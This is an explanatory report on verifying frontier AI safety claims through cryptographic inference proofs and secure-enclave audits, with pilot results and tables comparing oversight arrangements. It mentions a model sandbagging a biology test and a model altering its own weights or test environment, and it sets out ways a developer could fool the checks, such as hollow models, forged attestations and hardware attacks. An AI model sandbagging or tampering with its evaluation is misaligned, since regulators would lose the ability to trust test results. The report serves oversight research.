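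Suppose a tiny layer has a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and its input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The correct product has rows (5, 5) and (9, 3). A cheating prover claims that the second row is (9, 4).

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2. In both the input matrix and the prover's claimed product, it adds seven times the first column to twice the second. The input matrix becomes (11, 23), and multiplying that by the weights gives (45, 69). The claimed product becomes (45, 71), so the claim is false. If the verifier draws each random number from a million possibilities, a wrong product will pass at most one time in a million. For matrices with thousands of rows and columns, this check takes far less work than redoing the full multiplication.

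In this example, the verifier saw the weights. To keep them secret, many proof systems use sumcheck. Every number in a matrix product is a sum, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a short polynomial, such as 3x² + x + 5, that must agree with its earlier replies. At the end, the verifier needs to check only one value, calculated from the committed weights at a random point. The prover uses the commitment to prove that this value is correct, mixing in random numbers so that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

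Checking a random point exposes cheating because two different polynomials rarely have the same value. If the highest power in either is 100, they match at no more than 100 points. A verifier who picks a point at random from about 2.1 billion has less than one chance in 20 million of picking one of those.

Some steps in a network, such as the one that turns raw scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these, the prover and verifier agree in advance on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

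The prover can derive each random number by hashing everything it has written so far, so the regulator does not have to stay online to send them. Hashing also stops the prover from choosing numbers that suit a false answer. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check.

These proofs are quick to check but take a lot of computation and memory to produce. AI chips are fast because they specialise in 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems calculate with whole numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the network, and for large models these values can exceed a chip's memory.

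### Falling costs, from zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run through the network) for a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) would take about 18 days at that rate. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. But a model can process a finished answer in one pass, and Xia and colleagues divide the 803 seconds by the 2,048 tokens in zkLLM's test to get about 0.39 seconds per token. Newer systems do prove whole answers at once.

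Xia and colleagues also list later systems. DeepProve handled 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million weights, using ordinary processors. The company Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100, a powerful AI chip. These speeds are not directly comparable because the systems used different hardware and security settings.

Anthropic and academic partners published a much larger demonstration, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, but the prover's work depends on the roughly 17 billion used for each token.

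Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these measurements:

| Measure | Result for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 |
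| Proving one request alone | About 17 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary running | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

A regulator could check these proofs on an ordinary computer, but the developer has to do most of the computation. Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, so proving every answer would be impractical. Proving one answer in every thousand would add only about 7% to 9% to the developer's total GPU time.

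### What FlashProve leaves open

FlashProve limits the prompt and answer together to 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words. Many current models write much more than that while reasoning about a hard question. An agent that works on a task for hours would exceed the limit almost immediately.

FlashProve also proves answers from a different version of the model than the one a company would normally run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this version calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, which round each result. The two versions can give different answers, particularly in long texts or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider would then be unable to prove an answer it had given. A regulator could require the provider to serve the whole-number version, but customers might get a slower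 or slightly different model.

The verifier's software also has to be correct. FlashProve has a fast verifier for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. The team also did not formally verify the prover. A bug in the prover should not make the verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, which is more of a concern for developers than for regulators.

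A proof about weights does not cover separate filters, such as the blocks to which SecureBio traced Grok 4.7's falling refusal rate. A developer could commit to its filters and routing rules, but it would also have to prove that they ran.

### Valid proofs from a hollow model

The developer decides what to commit to, and Gong and colleagues show how a dishonest provider could exploit this. In the models they study, each layer calculates a correction and adds it to its input. If the weights that produce the correction are all zero, the layer passes its input on unchanged.

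A provider could declare an 80-layer model, fill 60 of the layers with weights that do nothing, and commit to all 80. It could then answer customers' questions by running only the other 20 layers, and its proofs would still be valid because the full model would give exactly the same answers. A provider could also make a model look wider than it is by copying a small model's weights across much larger matrices.

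The trick leaves soundness intact, since every statement the provider proves is true. But customers assume that the proof also shows how much work the provider did. The weights are hidden, so a verifier cannot distinguish a hollow model from a genuine one by comparing proofs.

Gong and colleagues call for further protections that tie a correct answer to a verifiable amount of computation. They suggest that behavioural tests of the model, comparisons with a reference model or data on how the provider's machines are running might expose a provider that exaggerates heavily, but did not test these methods.

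The trick could undermine one use that Anthropic proposes for FlashProve. If governments agreed to slow AI development, a regulator might want proof that a company was using its chips to answer customers, not to train a new model. The company could use a hollow model to answer customers with a fraction of the declared computation, then use the spare chips for training.

For most safety claims, hollow weights matter less than whether anyone has tested the committed model, which an auditor can do without seeing the weights. For example, the auditor could ask the model 2,000 biology questions and have the developer prove a random sample of the answers against its commitment. If the developer later proves customers' answers against the same commitment, the regulator knows that the same weights produced both. Idle layers then make little difference, because customers are using the model that the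 auditor tested. Gong and colleagues' attack does not apply where the commitment refers to a known reference model.

The weights could still contain a flaw that the auditor's questions missed, including the deliberately hidden kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

### Cheaper checks for someone who holds the weights

A verifier with a copy of the weights could run the model again and compare answers, but the answers often differ even when the provider ran the stated model. Floating-point rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the hardware and with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that gave Qwen-3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, on a setting that always picks the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers.

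TOPLOC allows for small differences between the provider's activations and the verifier's. For each answer, the provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the same text and checks whether its activations are close enough to those in the record.

Karvonen and colleagues found two weaknesses in TOPLOC. It applies one threshold to all models, which is too loose to catch small changes such as the use of a compressed version of the claimed model. It also does not establish which model generated the text. A provider could generate an answer with another model, run the claimed model over it and send valid activations.

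Token-DiFR checks the choice of each token. Models usually pick the next token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and verifier run the same model with the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the experiments more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the stated model. It requires no extra work from the provider, because the answer itself is the evidence.

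A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect the same compression, but like TOPLOC it requires the provider to send data about activations. Subtler changes are harder to detect. Token-DiFR struggled to detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers when the provider and verifier used different types of chip.

These methods work well for public models, whose weights anyone can download. They can also help a developer monitor its own servers. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before the company noticed.

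For a secret model, the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song notes that a customer never has all of these. A regulator could ask for a copy of the weights, but that would bring back the risk of theft. An auditor could instead rerun answers on the developer's premises, but would then have to trust the developer's computer or use secure hardware.

Song proposes a compromise that keeps the weights secret. The provider runs the model normally, commits to a record of the intermediate values, and proves only a random sample of the steps. This avoids the mismatch between whole numbers and floating-point numbers, because each sampled step only has to be correct to within normal rounding. In Song's tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 3.8 million honest steps.

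Under the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that this is enough to catch the common frauds, since a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model gets every step wrong. It would be too loose for a safety regulator, because the dangerous part of an answer might be two sentences long. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6.

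Song's design uses many samples, even at the default setting, because a provider that derives its own random numbers by hashing can make proofs in private until the selection misses every bad step. If half the steps are wrong, ten random samples will catch the provider more than 999 times in 1,000 in a single attempt. The design uses enough samples to defeat a provider that tries about 18 billion billion times.

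The method is also at an early stage. Song, an independent researcher, needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove that an answer came from a model with only 600 million weights.

### Checking a random sample of answers

Suppose 1% of a company's answers secretly come from another model, and the regulator picks 300 answers at random and demands a proof for each. The chance that none of the 300 came from the other model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted answer.

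| Share of answers from another model | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Chance in 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The size of the service hardly affects these figures. At the speeds reported for FlashProve, one H100 could prove 300 full-length requests in about 46 minutes. The regulator would download 5.6 GB and spend about 85 minutes checking the proofs. This kind of official check is therefore already practical for short answers.

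A company that substituted another model only on biology questions might affect far less than 0.1% of its traffic, so a regulator concerned about biology should draw all 300 answers from biology questions.

The company must also not know which answers the regulator will check until it has given them, or it could use the right model for those alone. The company could publish a hash tree of all its answers at the end of each day, and the regulator could choose from the tree. Customers could check that their answers were in it, which would make it risky for the company to leave any out. Customers' prompts may be private, so the company would have to get their consent or use a proof that hides the prompt as well as the weights. The regulator could avoid the privacy problem by asking its own questions through ordinary accounts, but the company might recognise them.

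The regulator also has to decide what to do when the company cannot produce a proof. If it accepts excuses, a dishonest company will report a technical fault whenever the regulator picks an answer that came from a substituted model. If it treats every missing proof as fraud, it will punish honest companies for rounding differences, so this rule is fair only if honest failures are very rare. Song aims for at most one in about a million answers.

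### Proofs about training and test scores

In principle, a developer could also prove how it trained a model by committing to the training data and proving that each weight update followed from that data and the stated method. If the developer also proved that certain biology papers were missing from the committed data, a regulator could check its claim to have removed them.

These proofs currently cost too much to use on frontier models. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system takes between 122 and 249 seconds to prove one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a full training run that cost $50 million, the proof would cost about $50 billion.

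Proving how a finished model performs takes much less computation. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves a committed checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chooses, however long the training took. The proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and a 512-token text, but that figure covers only some of the model's operations.

A developer could use such a proof to support a published test result. However, the developer would see the auditor's questions when it ran the model on them, so the auditor could not safely reuse them. Some results also depend on human judgement. A proof can show that a model wrote a particular laboratory plan, but a biologist still has to decide whether the plan would work.

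### Which of the five links a proof secures

| Link | What a proof can establish |
|---|---|
| The test is valid | Nothing |
| The tester ran it as stated | The reported answers followed from the stated prompts, but the developer may have left out other runs or graded the answers badly |
| The tester ran it on the stated model | The answers came from the committed weights |
| That model is the one in use | The same weights produced the customers' answers that the developer proved; random checks limit how many others could come from another model |
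| Nothing relevant has changed since | The weights are still the same at each new check, but the filters may have changed |

Proofs are strongest on the third and fourth links, where the regulator otherwise depends most on the developer's word. Nobody outside the company sees the weights, but the regulator has to trust the cryptography and the verifier's software.

A proof of this kind cannot show that a model is safe. If a model recognises a biology test and deliberately answers poorly, the developer can still prove that every answer came from that model. The regulator would know exactly which weights produced the low score, but not whether those weights could help someone make a weapon.

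## Tests run inside secure hardware

A cryptographic proof keeps a model's weights secret, but the developer still runs the model and so sees the auditor's questions. A secure enclave can hide both, because the developer sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the questions, and neither can read what the other supplied. On recent chips, enclaves slow a model by only a few per cent, while FlashProve needs about 72 times the normal GPU time. However, the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, in practice, whoever guards the machine.

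### How a chip vouches for its software

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that enclaves separate three roles. A cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory should therefore get only scrambled data.

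The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave has loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the resulting hashes, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip.

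A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, an outsider can build a copy, hash it and compare the two hashes. The software also has to block remote logins, or an administrator could change the code after the chip signs the hash.

### An audit from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a project at the University of Cambridge, designed an audit around these functions. With some details from Trask and colleagues' description, it runs as follows:

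1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image, measures itself and creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the public key together, so that an impostor cannot attach its own key to a genuine report.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurements with the values they expect. Each also checks that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, which stops anyone from replaying an old report.
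5. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the code and questions, so that only this enclave can read them.
6. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements.
7. A single overall result leaves the enclave, with a signed record that links it to the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The enclave posts the record to a public log.

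Anyone who reads the log learns that weights with a certain hash got a certain score on a certain test.

### The Cambridge prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU, so they chose a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processor cores and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

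| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU ($0.12). The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the ordinary processor, which cost $2.61. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The enclave itself cut the speed by only about 10%, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much to rent.

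Compression is a more serious problem for a safety test. Under the protocol, a developer can compress a model inside an enclave and get a signed record that the compressed version came from the full one, but the record does not show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered fewer knowledge questions correctly, partly because it also had less room for text. On a test of dangerous biology knowledge, a similar drop would make the full model look safer than it is.

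Schnabl and colleagues also had trouble with memory, because these enclaves have no permanent storage and must load the weights again for every audit. They expected a GPU version to cost about five times as much as an ordinary run. Later tests on GPUs with built-in protection did much better.

### Reading the internals of a large model

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined how outsiders could securely run tests that go beyond asking a model questions and reading its answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, later tested whether an auditor could read a large model's activations inside an enclave. The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results and was written for Tinfoil, which sells the platform Pour Demain used.

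With the auditor's tools attached, the model ran 33% to 38% slower inside the enclave than outside it. Without the tools, the enclave slowed the model by about 5% to 7%. For GLM-5.1 itself, the slowdown was 33.4% with the tools and 6.7% without them. The 38% figure seems to come from a different set-up.

Most of the extra delay comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in an enclave, but the main processor has to send it instructions over an encrypted link. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally, the software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording would skip the copying, so the tool turns recording off. Every instruction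 then has to cross the encrypted link separately.

McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this by turning recording off without attaching the tool. The enclave then slowed the model by 33.1%, nearly the whole effect. In the same comparison, turning recording off made a model running without an enclave about 3.6 times slower, a much larger loss than encryption caused. A better tool could leave most layers recorded and interrupt only those the auditor wants to read.

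*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traced the slowdown on newer chips to the same cause. Sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off. Well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their speed, while badly configured ones lost 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, another company in this business, so both sets of figures come from people with a reason to want low numbers. But a survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), cites a similar 4% to 8% for Nvidia's older H100. Scale is a bigger uncertainty, because each of these tests used a single machine. Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder when a model is spread over several machines, but they did not measure the overhead.

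### Two pilots with AI companies

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of this approach by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK institute. Instead of confidential material, the partners used GPT-2, a small, old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the partners spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

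The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it that August (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI auditing non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

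Both parties are supposed to approve all the code before it runs, but the code that runs a model can itself be a trade secret because it reveals the architecture. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding and multiplying, and none that could send data out of the enclave. The auditor does not learn how the model works but can be fairly confident that the hidden code will not copy the questions.

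In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because rewriting it to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild parts of the operating system and get an identical file, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew it could not read all the code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a pilot with a willing partner. A regulator investigating a developer it distrusted would need more assurance, because here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped check the evidence.

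### Anthropic's design for everyday use

Developers have their own reasons to use enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research into protecting the company's weights and its customers' prompts. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called a loader, which passes them to the AI chip. A separate computer, the keyserver, releases the decryption key only after the loader proves it is running the approved software. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed them.

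This design could be useful to a regulator, although Anthropic did not develop it for that. The company is considering letting other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. If the only keyserver belonged to an auditor, the developer could not run the protected copy of the model with unapproved software. Anthropic also suggests that the loader could refuse to run a request unless a safety classifier had signed it. Unlike FlashProve's proofs, the attestation would then cover the classifier as well as the weights.

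Not every AI chip can protect its own memory. Google's own AI chips did not yet support this protection, according to elsiejang1's report from an October 2025 workshop, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. To cover such chips, Anthropic's full report, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, also considers connecting them to an enclave on the main processor. Anthropic says that for now it would rely on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and secure the software that separates customers.

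### When the owner of the machine attacks it

Chip makers design enclaves assuming that someone trustworthy controls physical access to the machines. In an AI audit, the developer often owns the machines or controls access to them, and it also has the strongest reason to falsify a result.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) show in *TEE.fail* what such an owner could do with physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign false attestations. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran unprotected GPU work while still passing Nvidia's check. On a recent AMD server, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected area.

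A dishonest developer with these abilities could run a safety test on an unprotected computer, read the questions and report any score it liked. The signature would still pass the auditor's check.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD said attacks requiring physical access fall outside what their products are meant to prevent. They gave the same answer about two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues also report Intel's statement that a software update cannot fix chips already in use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says a fix requires new hardware, but notes that these attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre because someone has to install a device in the machine.

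Another attack needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, exploited a flaw to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current type of enclave. They needed full control of the host machine, including the ability to replace its firmware. A developer would have that control over its own servers. With the root secret, an attacker can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw. AMD published a notice about the flaw, but replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" about the extraction of the root secret, because the attack depends on that flaw. A regulator could refuse attestations from Milan processors, but only if it knew about the attack.

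Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees. These attacks weaken that argument, because an owner with enough access may not need the manufacturer's help.

A regulator could respond by holding the test in a building that the developer does not control. The developer would then have to trust the building's operator, who could use the same attacks to steal the weights. Alternatively, inspectors could examine the developer's machines, seal them and record which chips they contain. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users have started to check a machine's location, or to accept only listed chips in places known to be secure. A regulator could keep a similar list for audits.

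### Side channels and partial protection

An attacker can sometimes infer a secret from a calculation's timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses. This kind of leak is called a side channel. It mainly threatens secrecy, so a test could give a correct result even if an attacker learned part of the weights or the test questions.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* points out that language models may be easier to observe than other programs, because they produce tokens one at a time, with a predictable sequence of memory accesses. Researchers have found many side channels in enclaves, but they have not systematically studied those specific to language models. The lack of published attacks on models is therefore weak evidence that enclaves protect them well.

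Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's protected mode disables detailed timing and profiling tools, which might otherwise reveal secrets. Auditors would also lose access to exact timings, which they might want for checking how much work a model was doing.

Some designs reduce overhead by keeping only the most sensitive calculations inside the enclave and sending the rest, disguised, to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) defeats designs that reuse the same secrets for the disguise. Its attack recovered a layer's secrets from an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes, and the paper reports that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. A second attack got past the checks meant to detect altered calculations. Full protection on recent GPUs adds so little overhead that a regulator has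 few reasons to accept partial protection.

### Leaks through permitted results

An enclave releases whatever its approved code outputs. If the auditor gets only a score out of 500, there are 501 possible results, so each score can carry about 9 bits of information. An auditor who rigged the test code to hide pieces of the weights in the score would need more than 3 billion runs to copy even the small compressed Llama.

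Activations are much larger. If a model has 60 layers and each passes on 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, an auditor who exported all the activations for a 1,000-token text would receive nearly a gigabyte. Enough exports of that size might reveal parts of the weights.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives auditors useful signals from a model's internals but never the raw weights, with controls on all outputs. The abstract calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready", but the interface still has to be built and tested. The enclaves are fast enough to fit that description, but it overstates their security where the developer physically controls the machines.

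Strict limits on which results can leave the enclave also restrict what an auditor can test. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves, so the full answers had to leave the enclave in encrypted form. This kind of test keeps the weights secret, but the auditor then holds possibly dangerous answers and has to protect them.

Putting an AI auditor inside the enclave is one way to release less information. *Auditor in a box* proposes that an AI model read both parties' confidential material and that each party receive only the agreed outputs. This could help verify claims about a company's conduct, since the AI could search a year of monitoring logs and report only whether there were gaps. But the enclave cannot guarantee that the AI interprets the logs correctly or follows its instructions. Because the proposal uses a model with public weights, a developer could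 also test ways of presenting its logs on an identical copy until it found one that hid the gaps.

### A signed record of a faulty test

Attestation shows which code ran, but the code may still be wrong. If the agreed test leaves a safety filter on by mistake, the chip will still sign the misleadingly low score. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues more broadly that attestation alone cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors.

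Errors are common even in well-funded systems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's review of the enclaves Meta uses to run AI features on private messages. The reviewers found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. Meta had a strong reason to avoid such errors, since a flaw could expose millions of people's messages. The review also shows that independent experts with access to the system can find them before attackers do.

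Secret code is harder to review. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that an enclave has to start with unencrypted code but can then load more from encrypted storage. Outsiders can read the startup code, but a serious mistake could be in the code that loads later. A regulator could require both parties to show their full code to a reviewer bound by confidentiality, as FDA reviewers are when they read a drug master file.

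### A different model after the audit

A developer could still pass an enclave audit with a harmless model and then serve customers with another.

Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in enclaves as well. Before the service starts, its enclave fetches the signed audit record and hashes the weights the developer has loaded. If the hash does not match the audited model, the enclave does not start the service. Customers receive each answer with a signed record that links it to the weights, the prompt and the audit result.

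With the 1% to 3% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured, a developer could do this for every answer, whereas FlashProve is practical only for a sample. But all the servers would need suitable chips. If a developer protected only half of its servers, the other half could run anything, and customers would notice only if they checked for the signed record. A regulator could check for it through ordinary customer accounts. The software in the enclave would also have to include the filters and the rules that route questions between models, because the signature covers only what runs inside the enclave.

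Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tried to alter its own weights or its test environment, because the hash would no longer match. This would require the enclave to keep measuring itself while the model ran, whereas attestation usually describes the software at the moment it loads.

### Whom the regulator has to trust

| Party | What the regulator relies on it for | How the check could fail unnoticed |
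|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Keeping the signing keys safe, and writing sound firmware that outsiders cannot read | Someone with a stolen key signs false reports that look genuine |
| Operator of the machine | Keeping attackers away from the hardware | The operator, or someone it lets in, tampers with the machine |
| Code reviewers | Confirming that the test measures the right thing and leaks nothing | The enclave faithfully runs a mistake that the reviewers missed |
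| Keeper of the log | Recording every audit and altering none | The log leaves out a bad result, or shows different readers different entries |

Each party can verify an attestation's signature independently, so neither has to trust the other's check. But they all rely on the same closed firmware. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that this firmware is identical for every user, because that makes it hard for an operator to target one victim with an altered version.

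The log matters because a developer could repeat an audit and publish only the best score. The party that hosts an enclave can always switch it off, and a developer that controls the network could block a record from reaching the log. An enclave could post an entry before the test begins, so that everyone could see if a result was missing. The regulator could also keep the log itself, or have two organisations hold copies.

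### Using more than one chip maker

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a regulator need not depend on any one manufacturer. They acknowledge that this makes the result harder to fake but also makes it easier to steal the secrets.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has secretly broken any given type of enclave, and the regulator accepts a result only if enclaves of three different types produce it. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that the attacker can fake all three results is 1 in 8,000. But the weights and questions are now in three enclaves, and the chance that at least one leaks them is about 14%.

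The gain would be smaller, because the chips' weaknesses are not independent. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD processors, and Nvidia's protection relies on an enclave in one of these processors. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the regulator would have to decide how large a difference in scores would suggest fraud.

Using enclaves from several chip makers makes more sense when the developer hosts the test. The main danger then is a faked result. The developer already has the weights, so extra types of enclave mainly put the auditor's questions at risk, and the auditor can write new ones. If someone else hosts the test, each extra type gives an outsider another chance to steal the weights, which the developer cannot replace.

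## One safety claim checked under each arrangement

A developer might claim that its publicly available model gives no significant help to someone trying to develop a new biological weapon. To check this, a regulator could read a confidential file about the model, place an evaluator inside the company, give an outside auditor structured access, have the test run in an enclave, or demand cryptographic proofs.

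The table shows how far each arrangement covers the five links between a test and the claim. An arrangement "secures" a link if the regulator no longer has to take the developer's word for it. It "supports" a link if it produces useful evidence but could still miss a mistake or deception.

| Link | Confidential file | Embedded evaluator | Structured access | Enclave test | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
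| The test is valid | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports | Leaves open |
| The tester ran it as stated | Supports | Supports | Supports | Secures | Supports |
| The tester ran it on the stated model | Leaves open | Supports | Leaves open | Secures | Secures |
| That model is the one in use | Leaves open | Supports | Supports | Leaves open | Secures, by random checks |
| Nothing relevant has changed since | Supports | Supports | Leaves open | Leaves open | Supports |

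Officials who read a confidential file could notice that a biology test was too easy, or that the developer had repeated it until the score fell. But they would have to trust the developer about which weights produced the answers. A duty to report changes would help show that the model in use is still the one tested, but only if the developer obeys it.

An embedded evaluator can gather evidence for all five links by reading the logs, watching a test, hashing the weights and asking staff what has changed since. But the evaluator cannot guarantee any of the links, because the company owns the machines, keeps the records and decides which employees the evaluator may talk to.

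An outside auditor with structured access can write new questions, turn off the filters and fine-tune the model. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to build statistical signatures of a model's answers, to check whether the public is using the model they examined. This check is difficult for a weapons test because the most informative version to test is one that the developer never trained to refuse, and its weights differ from the public model's.

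An enclave secures the second and third links as long as nobody has broken the hardware. It also supports validity, because a developer that never sees the questions cannot train on them. It cannot show which model customers use unless the public service also runs in enclaves. Proofs can connect customers' answers to the committed weights, but they cannot show that the test used the right questions.

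### Costs and hidden failures

| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | What it establishes | Whom the regulator must trust | Typical unnoticed failure | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential file | Officials read the documents; the weights stay with the developer | Whether the developer's evidence, if true, supports the claim | The developer's records and its own reviewers | A false record, or a danger that nobody recognises | Salaries of expert staff; no AI programme exists to price | Routine for drugs; at the discussion stage for AI |
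| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator sees records, staff and models | Whether the company did what it said | The evaluator's judgement and the company's records | A system or record the evaluator never hears about | Perhaps $1 million or more for several months | Pilots under way |
| Structured access | The auditor sees answers and some internal signals | What the auditor could get the model to do | The auditor's skill and the developer's interface | A different model behind the interface, or a dangerous prompt nobody tried | Perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit | In use, mostly with shallow access |
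| Enclave test | Nobody outside the company sees the weights | Stated code gave this result on these weights | The chip maker, the machine's guards and the code reviewers | A forged attestation, or a faulty test run faithfully | A few per cent more computing, plus engineering | First pilot with real secrets completed |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody outside the company | The committed weights gave this answer | The cryptography and the verifier's software | Valid proofs from a model that hides what it can do | About 72 times the normal GPU time for each proved answer | Prototype for short answers |

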